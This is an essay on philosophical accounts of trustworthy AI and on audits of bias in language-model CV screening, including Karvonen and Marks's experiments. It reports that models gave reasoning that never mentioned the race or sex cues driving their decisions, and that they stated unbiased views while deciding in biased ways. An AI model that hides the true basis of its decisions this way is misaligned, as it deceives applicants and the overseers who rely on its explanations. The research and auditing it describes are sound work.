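An obligation of this kind is a function-based obligation. Something can have a function because its designers intended it (a design function) or because of a history of success (an etiological function). Hearts, for example, have the etiological function of pumping blood because earlier hearts kept their owners alive by pumping it, which helps explain why hearts still exist. A kitchen knife normally has the function of cutting on both grounds, since its designer meant it to cut and people keep making knives because knives have cut well.

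An AI system's design function and its etiological function can conflict. If designers deliberately built a tumour detector that ignored the most common tumours, it would work as they intended. But tumour detectors stay in use because they find tumours, so this one would still fail to do what it ought to do. In such cases, Kelp and Simion give priority to the etiological function.

They use this account to explain the many official lists of what makes AI trustworthy, which typically include safety, fairness and explainability. A property belongs on the list for a particular system if the system needs it to do what it ought to do. A credit-scoring system should be explainable because people who are refused a mortgage need to know how to improve their score. A tumour detector may not need to be explainable to patients, who would understand little of the explanation. Fairness likewise belongs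 on the list when treating people fairly is part of how a type of system does the work that keeps it in use.

So whether the copying tool ought to be fair depends on why employers keep using hiring tools. If the reason is that the tools save recruiters' time, then copying the recruiters is enough, and the tool has no function-based obligation to be fair. If the reason is that the tools find people who can do the job, the tool seems to do worse, since it turns away 70 percent of the qualified women. But everyone it selects is qualified, so an employer with fewer vacancies than good applicants could fill every post with a capable person and have no reason to complain. Even if employers use hiring tools to find capable people, then, it is doubtful that the discrimination counts as a malfunction. It is also strange that whether the tool ought to be fair should depend on why employers keep using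 such tools.

In *The Trustworthiness of AI*, Choi objects to an earlier step, the inference from having a function to having an obligation. Kelp and Simion reply that the obligation is narrower than Choi supposes. A satnav that nobody installs in a car guides no one, but it breaches no obligation, because it is not in normal conditions. This reply clarifies what the obligation is but does not explain why having a function creates one. A defender could say that "ought" means no more here than in "the heart ought to pump blood". That is hard to deny, but an "ought" in that sense gives the rejected women no complaint against the tool.

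### The recommender and the gang member

In their replies to critics, Kelp and Simion discuss J. Adam Carter's objection about YouTube's recommender system, whose function is to keep people watching. It could do this perfectly while spreading conspiracy theories, and their account would then seem to count it as fully trustworthy, which Carter thinks is plainly wrong. One way to avoid this result would be to count only functions that involve representing things accurately, such as identifying tumours. But then AlphaCode, a system for writing useful computer code, could not be trustworthy however well it worked.

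The copying tool is also a problem for that solution. Its task is to represent which applicants the recruiters would have interviewed, and it does so without error. A rule that counted only accurate representation would exclude the recommender and admit the discriminatory tool.

Kelp and Simion instead accept that the recommender is trustworthy when it comes to keeping people watching, but not when it comes to preventing conspiracy theories, because that is not among its functions. They compare it to a gang member who promptly carries out a killing his boss ordered. The killing is abhorrent, but it counts towards his being a trustworthy gang member. Moral norms apply to the people who run the recommender, and may require them to use it cautiously, change it or switch it off. But according to Kelp and Simion, those norms do not affect how trustworthy the recommender is.

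By the same reasoning, the tool is a trustworthy copier, and the employer has a moral reason not to use it. This is consistent, but it makes the account less appealing. The account was supposed to explain why fairness is on the lists, and now fairness belongs there only if a system's function happens to include it. If an update made the tool treat women equally, it would copy the recruiters less well and so become a less trustworthy copier. An applicant who says that the tool ought to treat her fairly cannot be referring to its design function. She must mean a norm from another source, and if that norm binds only the people who use the tool, Kelp and Simion's view of who has to correct the unfairness is close to Ryan's.

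Rune Nyrup argues that the norm applies to the tool as well. He agrees that trustworthiness is a disposition to meet obligations, but he derives an AI system's obligations from the norms that should govern the social practices it takes part in. These are, roughly, the norms that would best allow a practice to achieve its overall social purpose. Recruiters ought not to discriminate, so a tool that takes over part of a recruiter's role ought not to discriminate either, regardless of what its designers intended or why it stays on the market.

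This proposal gives the most natural result for the copying tool. Kelp and Simion object that some practices have unjust purposes, and a system that served one well would again count as trustworthy. Nyrup suggests defining social practices as patterns of behaviour that benefit everyone or that let people hold each other accountable, but then whatever YouTube's recommender is part of might not be a social practice. Kelp and Simion also think the proposal applies moral norms too widely. Machines have replaced people in factories, and it seems implausible that a machine is subject to moral norms because a worker used to do its job.

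The factory example is less damaging than it looks. A welder's duties are mostly about the quality of the weld, and it is not odd to say that a welding robot ought to make sound welds. Some of a recruiter's duties are owed to applicants, and the copying tool does the part of the job those duties apply to. The worry about unjust practices is more serious. If everyone in an industry had always treated recruitment as a way to keep women out, Nyrup would need a moral standard from outside the practice to criticise it. He could then use that standard to criticise the tool directly.

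### Networks and betrayal

*Network of AI and trustworthy* (Song, 2023) keeps goodwill as a condition of trustworthiness but requires it of the people and organisations involved with an AI system, not of the system itself. The paper argues that people should ask whether the whole network of technology, designers, companies and legal institutions is trustworthy. On this view, the network is trustworthy if the technology is reliable and the people and organisations are trustworthy.

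Kelp and Simion reply that a network can inflict systemic racism or sexism even if every part of it is reliable or well-meaning. The copying tool, for example, copies reliably, and neither the vendor nor the employer wishes women harm. Song could answer that a company with real goodwill would have counted how many women it was interviewing. That is a fair answer, but it makes goodwill include a duty to look for discrimination, and the answer then depends mostly on that duty.

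*Beyond the algorithm* (Song, Savulescu and Dunn, 2026) reworks the network account using "lexical" thresholds. A system that fails a requirement with lexical priority cannot make up for it by doing well on lower-ranked requirements. If freedom from discrimination had such a threshold, the tool's perfect accuracy could not make up for how it treats women.

Ryan would disagree that the tool earns trust by belonging to a network. Buechner and Tavani argue that people can place a diffuse trust in groups that include both humans and software, such as when they bid on eBay. Ryan replies that bidders trust eBay, or the people who work there, to deal with fraud, and merely rely on its algorithms. Likewise, a passenger who gets bad service may resent the airline without resenting any particular employee, and it is hard to see why trust or resentment towards a company must extend to its software.

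Song also objects that on Kelp and Simion's account an AI system could betray people, which seems absurd. Kelp and Simion first question whether this follows. Someone can be perfectly trustworthy even if a prankster has spread convincing evidence that he is not, and in that case nobody ought to trust him. So calling an AI system trustworthy does not imply that anyone may trust it, let alone that it could betray them.

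They then argue that betrayal by AI may not be absurd. They use the example of the colleague who brings sandwiches to suggest that betrayal, unlike disappointment, depends on being entitled to a normative expectation. Norms that come from an AI system's functions apply to what it does. If these norms entitle people to such an expectation, and betrayal requires nothing more, then an AI system can betray them.

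The argument is weakest where it moves from a normative expectation to betrayal. Function-based norms also apply to hearts, but a heart that stops beating has not betrayed anyone. In Hawley's example, John does not betray anyone by failing to bring sandwiches if he has merely been in the habit of bringing them. He could do so only in the other version, where he has arguably made a commitment to his co-worker and can recognise it and apologise for breaking it. A tool can fall short of a standard without having made a commitment or being able to recognise one or apologise for breaking it.

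Kelp and Simion have another argument that does not depend on that step. Believers trust God while holding that God could never betray them, so perhaps trust does not require the possibility of betrayal. If so, Ryan cannot show that nobody can trust an AI system just by showing that it cannot betray anyone.

Even if a tool could betray someone, the women could not claim that this one had betrayed them. It is designed to copy the recruiters' decisions exactly for the employer, and the women lose interviews because it does this well. If anyone could complain of betrayal, it would be the employer, when the tool copied those decisions badly.

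### Trusting the makers through the tool

In *Keep trusting!*, Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023) argue for keeping the idea of trustworthy AI, though they describe a difficulty for both sides. If trust depends only on evidence about performance, trustworthy AI hardly differs from reliable AI. If trust depends on motives and goodwill, calling AI trustworthy looks like a category mistake.

*Trust in medical artificial intelligence* (Nickel, 2022) offers a way to hold an AI system to a norm without assuming that it has a conscience. A clinician who used to judge for herself which frail patients should have a certain treatment might now largely follow a colour-coded risk score. She has given the application what Nickel calls discretionary authority, by letting it settle a question that no fixed rule settles. She trusts it if she does this because she expects that it will answer well and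 that, given its purpose, it should.

The people who design and deploy the application have invited the clinician to give it this authority, so they take on an obligation to make sure that it answers the question without undercutting values such as fairness, well-being, efficiency and transparency. The application is "the object, but not the bearer" of this obligation. The clinician has probably never met these people, but Nickel thinks she can trust them through the application, somewhat as a listener can judge an unknown composer through the music.

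This addresses Ryan's main worry, because nobody has to suppose that the application has feelings or can take the blame. Nickel also suggests some questions for checking whether trust is sound. One is which question the user has handed over. The copying tool predicts whom the recruiters would have interviewed, but the employer uses its output to decide whom to interview. Its perfect record is an excellent reason to rely on its predictions, but almost no reason to give it authority over that decision. Another is whether the tool's authority stays within proper limits. Nickel warns about automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine even when one's own judgement should raise doubts. A recruiter who noticed how few women were reaching the interview stage might say nothing because the tool had never been wrong.

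Nickel's account is less helpful to the applicant. For Nickel, the practitioners owe their obligation to the clinician because her authority passed to the application. In hiring, the vendor would likewise owe its obligation to the employer. The applicant has not handed over any authority. She sends her CV through the tool because she has no other way to reach a recruiter, and Nickel says that accepting something for lack of a better option is not trust. If the employer knew about the bias and was happy with it, the vendor would have let down nobody who trusted it, but the women would have just as much reason to complain. Their claim must therefore rest on the more general duties that Nickel accepts practitioners also have.

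### Whether reliability is enough

Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines*, agree with Ryan that AI cannot be morally trustworthy, and add that people do not need it to be. Moral trustworthiness would require a system to do the right thing for the right reasons. They draw on the philosopher Allan Gibbard to distinguish following a rule from responding to a norm, which requires an agent to feel or understand the norm. Two dogs that meet on neutral ground go through a kind of ritual because their emotions move them to, and people can also think about a norm as a norm. An AI system that updates its predictions is not moved by emotions and does not think about norms as norms.

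Dorsch and Deroy's main example is a tool that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use to score reports of mistreatment. Above a certain score an investigation is mandatory, and below it a member of staff decides whether to investigate. Their argument has three premises. First, staff and families are vulnerable because the score may be wrong. Second, staff can reduce this vulnerability if they can tell when to rely on the score and when to depart from it. Third, giving the tool a moral sense would not help them tell, because even a perfectly moral colleague might be bad at predicting which children are in danger. Dorsch and Deroy conclude that designers should aim for reliability, which they define as consistent competence, both in actual cases and in relevant cases that might have arisen.

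Consistent competence is itself a normative standard, since a system can fall short of it. Dorsch and Deroy want systems to report how reliable each output is and to give explanations, so that users can apply this standard. They cite experiments in which people who saw reliability scores were better at judging when to follow a system.

One measure they recommend is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of selected cases that are correct) with recall (the share of correct cases that the system selects). The score is twice the product of precision and recall, divided by their sum. It describes a model's record over many cases, so a recruiter cannot use it to judge how far to rely on a particular decision. The score also depends heavily on what counts as correct.

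| What counts as a correct selection | Precision | Recall | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone the recruiters would have interviewed | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| A qualified man, among the men | 100% | 60% | 0.75 |
| A qualified woman, among the women | 100% | 30% | 0.46 |

The copying tool reproduces the recruiters' decisions perfectly, but when it is judged against applicants' qualifications, it does worse for women than for men, and its discrimination shows up as a lack of reliability. This supports Dorsch and Deroy to some extent, but someone first has to choose the right benchmark, as with the software that predicted health costs.

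The explanations might help more. Dorsch and Deroy recommend counterfactual ones, which state how the output would change if some fact about the case were different. If such an explanation showed that the copying tool would have selected an applicant had she been a man, a recruiter would see the problem at once, but only because the recruiter already thought that sex should make no difference.

Dorsch and Deroy limit their case to systems with a "ground truth", a record of correct answers against which people can check the outputs. They also say that competence has nothing to do with morality, since someone can be a competent liar. They could therefore call the copying tool reliable and its use wrong. But their premise about vulnerability concerns people who suffer when an output is wrong, whereas the women suffer when the tool copies correctly. A moral sense might help here, since a decent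 human assistant asked to copy the recruiters' decisions might notice the pattern and object. So reliability may be all a recruiter needs to decide how far to follow the tool, but it is not enough to decide whether to use it.

Ferrario (2025), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, treats trust as a property of reliance itself. Reliance should be appropriate, meaning that people follow correct outputs and reject incorrect ones. It should also be efficient and based on what the system can do. Trust is the degree to which reliance is efficient. For example, two lung specialists might use the same system to read X-rays and do equally well. One constantly checks the documentation and asks colleagues for second opinions, while the other spends little time checking. Other things being equal, the second has more trust in the system, in Ferrario's sense.

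This definition is practical because researchers can measure time spent checking more easily than an expectation of goodwill, and because it applies to machines without pretending that they are people. Ferrario says that ethical considerations can explain how and why people trust but do not define trust. An employer that stopped checking the copying tool after a thousand perfect copies would therefore trust it highly, and with good reason if the employer only wanted copies. But an employer that checks less also has fewer chances to notice who is missing from the interviews. Ferrario's account of trust includes only the gains and losses of the person who relies on the system, so it leaves out those of the rejected women, who do not rely on it.

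### Who answers for the rejected women

None of these philosophers thinks that the tool could apologise to the women or compensate them. Dorsch and Deroy explain that even blaming it would be pointless, because praise and blame are ways of shaping someone's conscience and the tool has none. Retraining could change its future decisions, but the vendor would have to do that, and the women who have already lost interviews would get nothing from it. The remaining question is which people must answer for the tool.

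Andreas Matthias argues that sometimes nobody can fairly be held responsible for what a learning system does, because it may behave in ways its makers could neither foresee nor control. Ryan replies that companies have always been responsible for making sure their products do not harm people, and that a product's greater autonomy does not remove this responsibility. Ryan adds that it would be good if the threat of being held responsible made companies more cautious about what they release. Nickel doubts that talk of trusting AI causes much confusion about who is responsible, and thinks a more likely cause of the confusion is the number of people involved in designing, deploying and maintaining a system.

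The copying tool fits Nickel's explanation better than Matthias's. Anyone who had counted the recruiters' past interviews by sex could easily have foreseen what a perfect copy would do. But each party can blame another. The vendor can say it delivered the copy it promised, the recruiters can say they no longer make the decisions, and the employer can say it left the matter to specialists.

The idea of a function helps sort out these excuses, even for people who doubt that it creates obligations, because it directs attention to what the tool was supposed to do. If the vendor honestly described the tool as a copy of past decisions, the tool worked and the employer put it to the wrong use. If the vendor advertised it as a fair way to find the best applicants, the vendor misled its customer, and Nickel would say that moral blame may be apt. Even then, the employer would have to answer to the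 women, because it chose whom to interview and could have checked the results. The remedy also depends on the tool's function. A vendor can repair a tool that malfunctions, but the copying tool has no fault to repair, so the employer has to give it a different task or stop using it.

Courts can reach this conclusion without a theory of trust. Connecticut's law already stops employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims, and Mobley's case may show how far a vendor can be liable alongside its customers.

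The applicant doesn't need such a theory either. When she says that the tool ought to treat her fairly, her remark can serve, like the shopper's list, as a standard for what the tool does, and whoever controls the tool has a duty to meet it. She need not have trusted the tool or think that it could betray her. If the employer replaced the tool with its old recruiters and they treated her unfairly, she would have the same complaint against the employer, but the recruiters would also have to answer for their decisions.

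## Language models: written rules on fairness and measured behaviour

The copying tool could not state a rule against discrimination, but a large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, can. Its developer publishes a document on how the model should behave, an employer can add rules in the prompt, and the model will repeat these rules on request. The rules do not show how the model will treat two applicants whose CVs differ only in the name, so that has to be tested. In one set of tests, the result changed when researchers did little more than describe the employer.

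### What developers say their models ought to do

The 29 October 2026 version of OpenAI's document, the Model Spec, grouped its guidance under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Fairness is not one of them. The closest is care, which according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) means attending to the circumstances of the people affected, following relevant social and professional norms, and doing work people can rely on. Treating applicants equally is presumably one of the professional norms of recruitment. This definition combines following norms with being reliable, although a model could do well at one and badly at the other.

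A 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec had a rule headed "Uphold fairness", which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz listed in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the October text with its predecessor and judged the two philosophically and practically similar, so the new headings probably don't mean that OpenAI has changed its mind about fairness.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) distinguishes defaults from hard rules, which neither users nor the businesses that build on a model can override. Most hard rules are prohibitions, including one on behaviour that could violate laws, which would presumably apply if an employer told a model to reject women. Defaults are what a model does unless told otherwise, and OpenAI uses them so that people can anticipate the model's behaviour. The company also values detailed policies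 because they reduce variation across similar prompts. But in its October announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI also asks for good judgement in situations that instructions don't explicitly address.

Anthropic relies more on judgement. Fortune (2026) reports that the company used to train Claude on a list of short principles, one of which was to prefer the least racist or sexist answer. In January 2026 it published *Claude's Constitution*, a long document that explains why it wants Claude to behave in certain ways. The document describes two ways to guide a model, clear rules and cultivated judgement, and concedes that clear rules are more transparent in advance. Anthropic still sets some hard constraints, but it hopes that Claude will understand and agree with the reasons for them. A critic in ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean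 for the future of Claude* doubts that this approach helps to keep Claude's outputs predictable.

Fixed rules and a model's own judgement both have drawbacks as ways to prevent discrimination. A rule such as "ignore the applicant's sex" lets people know what to expect and makes a breach easy to identify. But Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) describes CV-screening tools that can't distinguish membership of a "Women in STEM" group from membership of a "Men in STEM" group, and argues that fairness sometimes requires a model to notice the difference. A model allowed to use its judgement could notice it, but if its judgement were poor, it could also favour one sex without breaking any rule that an applicant could point to.

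### From the document to the model

Developers use these texts to train and test their models. Anthropic uses the constitution to create artificial training examples for Claude, according to the technology site The Decoder. OpenAI trains its models to follow the Spec and tests them with a set of scenarios. Newer models comply better than older ones on these tests, though OpenAI says a small part of the improvement comes from judging old models by recent policies. A published rule is therefore some evidence of how a model behaves, since the company that wrote it is trying to produce the behaviour it describes.

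OpenAI's Model Spec is weak evidence of how its models behave, for reasons OpenAI itself gives. The company usually writes the Spec for zero to three months ahead, so training may lag behind the text. Training may also teach the wrong behaviour by accident, and it can't cover every situation. A model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, and then behave differently elsewhere. For example, a model that learned to be fair in exercises that look like fairness tests might not be fair when it screens CVs for a car company. When OpenAI rewrote the Spec in October, it said its current models did not yet fully reflect the new version, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026).

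The Spec is partly like the shopper's list described earlier and partly like the detective's. OpenAI says that the document is in many ways descriptive but also a target. It wants people to be able to form accurate expectations from the text and point to it when a model surprises them. If training produces behaviour that conflicts with the Spec, the company may change either one. That is sensible for a matter such as tone. But if a model favoured one sex and OpenAI amended the Spec to match, it would be giving up a norm because the model had breached it. Applicants could still demand equal treatment, because their claim does not depend on OpenAI's wording.

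Testing scenarios one at a time is also a poor way to find discrimination. A grader can see that a single answer is rude or false, but may miss a tendency to interview women slightly more often than men, because each decision can look reasonable by itself. Examples in a written norm have a similar limit. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Spec have overdetermined answers and so don't teach what to do in difficult cases.

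### How an audit works

An audit compares many decisions. The method comes from studies of human employers, such as Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan's 2003 field experiment *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* With a language model, an auditor typically does the following:

1. Collect real CVs and remove the names and other signs of sex or race.
2. Make two copies of each CV that differ only in a name or pronoun.
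3. Give each copy to the model separately with the same instructions, and record whether it recommends an interview.
4. Subtract one group's interview rate from the other's, and calculate how much of the gap could be due to chance.
5. Repeat the test with new runs, other names and other instructions.

Suppose an auditor tests 200 CVs, each once under a woman's name and once under a man's. The model accepts both copies of 80 CVs and rejects both copies of 90. It accepts only the woman's copy of 20 CVs and only the man's copy of 10. In total, it accepts 100 of the women's copies (50 percent) and 90 of the men's (45 percent), a gap of 5 percentage points.

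The gap comes entirely from the 30 CVs with split decisions. If the model accepts only the woman's copy of W CVs and only the man's copy of M CVs, out of n in total, the gap is (W − M)/n. Its standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary by chance, is about

√(W + M − (W − M)²/n) / n

In the example, the standard error is √29.5/200, or 2.7 points. The 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the gap, from −0.3 to 10.3 points, so the auditor can't quite rule out that the model treats the sexes alike. With 800 CVs and the same proportions, the interval would be 2.3 to 7.7 points, and the auditor could rule it out. A small audit may therefore miss a gap that would affect thousands of applicants.

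Only the name differs, so a real gap means that the model treats some people worse because of their sex or race, which is direct discrimination. The auditor doesn't need to know who is qualified, whereas someone comparing error rates does. But most language models' output is partly random, so the same CV can get different answers. If the model in the example gave split decisions on 10 percent of CVs even when both copies had the same name, most of the split decisions on 15 percent of CVs in the audit could be noise. Repeated runs show how many of them are.

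### Hiring prompts with realistic detail

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, started from two earlier test designs in which simple instructions had been enough to remove bias. One used short scenarios written by a language model. The other used real CVs, and Karvonen and Marks kept about 110 of these, all from information technology. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and four models that anyone can download: Mistral Small 24B, Gemma-2 27B and two sizes of Gemma-3.

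Each prompt told the model to screen candidates and included one of four instructions against bias. The simplest was a reminder that discrimination is illegal. Another forbade discrimination in either direction, including in favour of historically disadvantaged groups. With short prompts, these instructions kept the gaps close to zero.

Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's description, the three commercial models recommended Black candidates for interview 6 to 9 percentage points more often than White candidates with the same CVs. The gap for Mistral Small rose from 2 to 11 points.

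| What the prompt for the commercial models included | Gap between Black and White candidates |
|---|---|
| Short prompt, yes-or-no answer | Close to zero |
| Meta's culture and job details, yes-or-no answer | 6 to 9 points in favour of Black candidates |
| The same details, with brief reasoning before the answer | No measurable gap |
| The same details and reasoning, plus an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent | The gap returns |

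Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone when told to accept only the top 10 percent, so for that condition Karvonen and Marks used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

These results are averages over the four instructions. For particular combinations of model, context and instruction, the gap reached 15 points. The error bars are calculated as if the four sets of results were independent, although they come from the same CVs. If the chance errors in the four sets were perfectly correlated, the correct intervals would be twice as wide. Chance is still an unlikely explanation, because whenever realistic detail produced a gap, the gap favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. This happened with descriptions of General Motors and Palantir as well as Meta. When Karvonen and Marks removed the language about diversity from Meta's description, gaps of similar size remained.

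A gap in this direction also breaches the norm of equal treatment, and Title VII protects White and male applicants too. The gap is hard to defend as a small correction for disadvantages that CVs don't show, because it appears or disappears depending on the wording of the prompt. The prompts also instructed the models not to discriminate, and one version expressly ruled out such corrections.

The size of a gap is also hard to interpret without the overall acceptance rate. Mistral Small accepted 87 percent of candidates with the simple prompts and 40 percent with the realistic ones. If half the candidates were Black and half White, an 11-point gap at an overall rate of 40 percent would mean rates of about 45 and 34 percent. That ratio of 0.76 fails the four-fifths rule, but the same gap at an overall rate of 87 percent would pass.

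Other audits have found different patterns. According to Karvonen and Marks, a large study by An and colleagues that included job descriptions and locations found race and gender biases of only 1 to 2 percent. The JobFair benchmark found bias against men, and another study found bias against candidates with disabilities. An employer that has tested a model for race and sex bias therefore knows little about how it treats disabled applicants.

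### Removing the bias from inside the model

Hiding names does not rule out racial discrimination, because a model can infer race from other details. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymous CVs. The models favoured candidates linked to Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over candidates linked to Georgetown and Emory. A college can also indicate prestige or region, so this result alone doesn't show that the models were responding to race.

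Stronger evidence came from altering the downloadable models internally. A language model turns text into lists of numbers called activations. Karvonen and Marks averaged the activations for scenarios about Black people and for scenarios about White people, and used the difference to find a direction, u, along which activations vary with race. They then moved every activation v to the midpoint b between the two groups along that direction:

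v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

Here ⟨v, u⟩ is v's position along u. After the edit, every candidate has the same position along that direction, halfway between the two groups. Karvonen and Marks did the same for sex. Gaps fell below 1 point in most tests and below 2.5 in all of them. The edit also reduced the gap between colleges, even though the directions came from scenarios that didn't involve colleges. This suggests that the models had been using the college as a clue to race.

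The edited models scored 0.1 to 3.7 points lower than before on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. These small losses support the conclusion of *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) that a well-designed hiring model can be both accurate and fair. However, the edit also changed how many candidates the models accepted. With realistic prompts, Gemma-3 12B accepted 53.5 percent of candidates before the edit and 67 percent after it.

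Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to correcting the bias, but the correction seems too small to explain this one. If the race gap had been 12 points, raising White candidates to the rate for Black candidates would have added 6 points to the average, and raising men to the rate for women would probably have added less. An employer could have ended up with a model that was fairer but also unexpectedly lenient.

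### Reasons that never mention the name

An employer may not be able to detect a model's bias by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Karvonen and Marks searched for words about race and gender in the reasoning of models with significant gaps, and also had GPT-4o review it. They found no case in which a model mentioned either as a reason. In a test where Claude 4 Sonnet favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points, it changed its decision on 63 CVs when the demographic details changed, but never acknowledged those details in its reasoning.

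In one example, Claude accepted a CV under the name Tamika Williams and rejected the same CV under the name Todd Baker. Both times it noted long technical experience, a mostly military background and a CV that could look more polished. It concluded that Williams's strengths made her worth interviewing despite the format, but that Baker's weaknesses might keep him out of the top tier. A recruiter who read only one of the explanations would have had no reason to object.

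A model's answers about stereotypes can be equally misleading. Bai and colleagues' *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (2025), which Karvonen and Marks cite, reports that models that reject stereotypes when asked directly still show them in word associations and decisions. For example, a model might answer that women and men are equally suited to management, but match men's names with words about offices and women's names with words about the home.

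The two papers' results don't conflict, because they come from different tasks. Someone who tested only a model's associations might have predicted that it would favour men in hiring, but in Karvonen and Marks's realistic prompts the gaps favoured women. It is safer to test a model's decisions directly than to infer them from its associations.

### What an audit lets an employer predict

A good audit supports only the prediction that the same model, with the same settings and prompt, will probably show a similar average gap on similar CVs. If an employer audits a model with a short prompt and then adds a page about the company's culture, or starts asking for the top 10 percent instead of everyone who is suitable, the audit no longer supports that prediction. Karvonen and Marks's tests left out detailed job descriptions, which most employers would include, so even their realistic prompts are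 an uncertain guide to an actual hiring process.

Models also change faster than most employers audit them. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), although businesses could still use it through OpenAI's programming interface. OpenAI added GPT-5.6 Sol to ChatGPT in July 2026 and plans to remove it on 23 December, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). An annual audit like the one New York City requires could still be current after the model it covers has been replaced. Karvonen and Marks's figures do not show how GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would treat the same CVs, but they are a good reason not to trust a test that uses only a bare prompt.

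A model can even change without getting a new name. In January 2026 OpenAI deliberately shortened two of the settings for how long GPT-5.2 Thinking reasons before it answers, and accidentally shortened a third, which it restored on 4 February. An employer that had audited the model in December would have been using a slightly different system for several weeks, partly because of a change that neither it nor OpenAI intended.

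In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues point out that fairness depends on context, but developers of general-purpose models often don't know how people will use them. The paper therefore considers the duties of both providers and the organisations that deploy the models. In hiring, the employer is usually best placed to run an audit, because it has the prompt and the CVs. The provider could help by announcing changes to the model and keeping old versions available until customers have tested the new ones.

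### Right once and right every time

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured how consistently models answer easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The test does not measure bias, but it shows why one good answer is weak evidence of reliability. It contains 136 families of four closely related prompts, and Kelly and colleagues ran each prompt six times on 18 models.

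From those runs they estimated the chance that a model would answer a prompt correctly at least once in four tries, and the chance that it would answer correctly all four times. The difference is the chance that it would get some answers right and some wrong. The strictest measure requires 16 correct answers, four for each prompt in a family.

| Model | Right on a single try | Four tries at one prompt: all fail | Four tries at one prompt: mixed results | All 16 tries right across a family |
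|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 2.1% | 0.4% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 3.0% | 3.2% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 4.7% | 3.8% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 16.4% | 31.0% | 18.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra is the most accurate model here and the most consistent in its mistakes. If it fails a prompt once, it will almost certainly fail it again. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite gives mixed results nearly a third of the time, so a single try is a much less reliable guide to what it will do next. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the strictest measure came from prompts a model failed every time, and half from prompts it failed only sometimes.

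A failure can be hard to foresee even if it recurs every time. When one of the best 12 models had failures in a family of four prompts, it usually failed on only one prompt and solved the other three in all six runs. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt, which accounted for 78 failures, compared with 11 for the other three combined. As in the hiring tests, a model's record on one wording was only a rough guide to how it would handle another.

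Gemini 4 Carbon was also more consistent when it spent more time reasoning, getting all 16 answers right in 63.1 percent of families at low effort and 80.5 percent at high effort. Changes to reasoning time like those OpenAI made to GPT-5.2 could therefore affect a model's consistency as well as its speed.

These percentages are not a reliable guide to CV screening, because Kelly and colleagues chose prompts that had made at least one model fail. Each of their questions also had a correct answer, whereas employers often disagree about who deserves an interview. Even without a correct answer, an auditor can check whether a model treats two copies of the same CV alike.

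### Stable and erratic bias

Two models can have the same average gap but behave very differently. Suppose each model is given two copies of every CV, one as a woman's and one as a man's, and accepts the women's copies 10 percentage points more often. The stable model always gives the same answer to the same copy. For one CV in ten it accepts the woman's copy and rejects the man's, and it treats both copies of the other nine alike. The erratic model has a 55 percent chance of accepting each woman's copy and a 45 percent chance of accepting each man's, whatever the CV contains.

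If the stable model rejects a man, the employer can resubmit his CV under a woman's name. If the model then accepts it, and repeated tests give the same two results, there is strong evidence that he was denied an interview because of his name. The employer can also find the other men affected and reverse those decisions. People who have tested the stable model can predict exactly when it will breach the norm of equal treatment.

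Resubmitting the CV a few times to the erratic model would prove almost nothing, because its answer often changes anyway. Distinguishing a 55 percent chance from a 45 percent chance for one CV would take nearly 200 runs of each copy. Every man has a lower chance than a woman with the same CV, but none can show that he would have got an interview if he had been a woman. The evidence is visible only in aggregate results, as it is for the older applicants suing Workday. The erratic model breaches both expectations, because applicants can't predict their own results and their names still affect their chances.

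Stability has a drawback for the people the model disadvantages. If many employers used the stable model with the same prompt, they would all reject a man whose CV was among the affected tenth, whereas with the erratic model he would sometimes get through.

The bias Karvonen and Marks found consistently favoured the same groups, but its size varied widely. From their results, one could predict whom a gap would favour in similar tests, but not whether a particular prompt would produce one. An employer could not safely correct the bias by taking a fixed number of points off women's scores, because some prompts would produce no gap. In the United States, adjusting scores by sex would also be illegal, so the employer would have to change the prompt or the model and repeat the audit.

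## How people form the two expectations of AI

An audit can show how a model treats matching CVs, but few applicants or recruiters see such an audit. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that people judge AI systems much as they judge strangers, quickly and from whatever cues they have. They can therefore trust a system more or less than it deserves.

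Psychologists can ask people whether they think a system will work well and behave ethically. To find out what people think the system ought to do, psychologists need other methods, such as measuring anger when it violates a norm or asking which behaviour is appropriate. What people think a system will do is easy to confuse with what they think it ought to do, because many questionnaires about trust include questions about ethics.

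### Performance trust and moral trust

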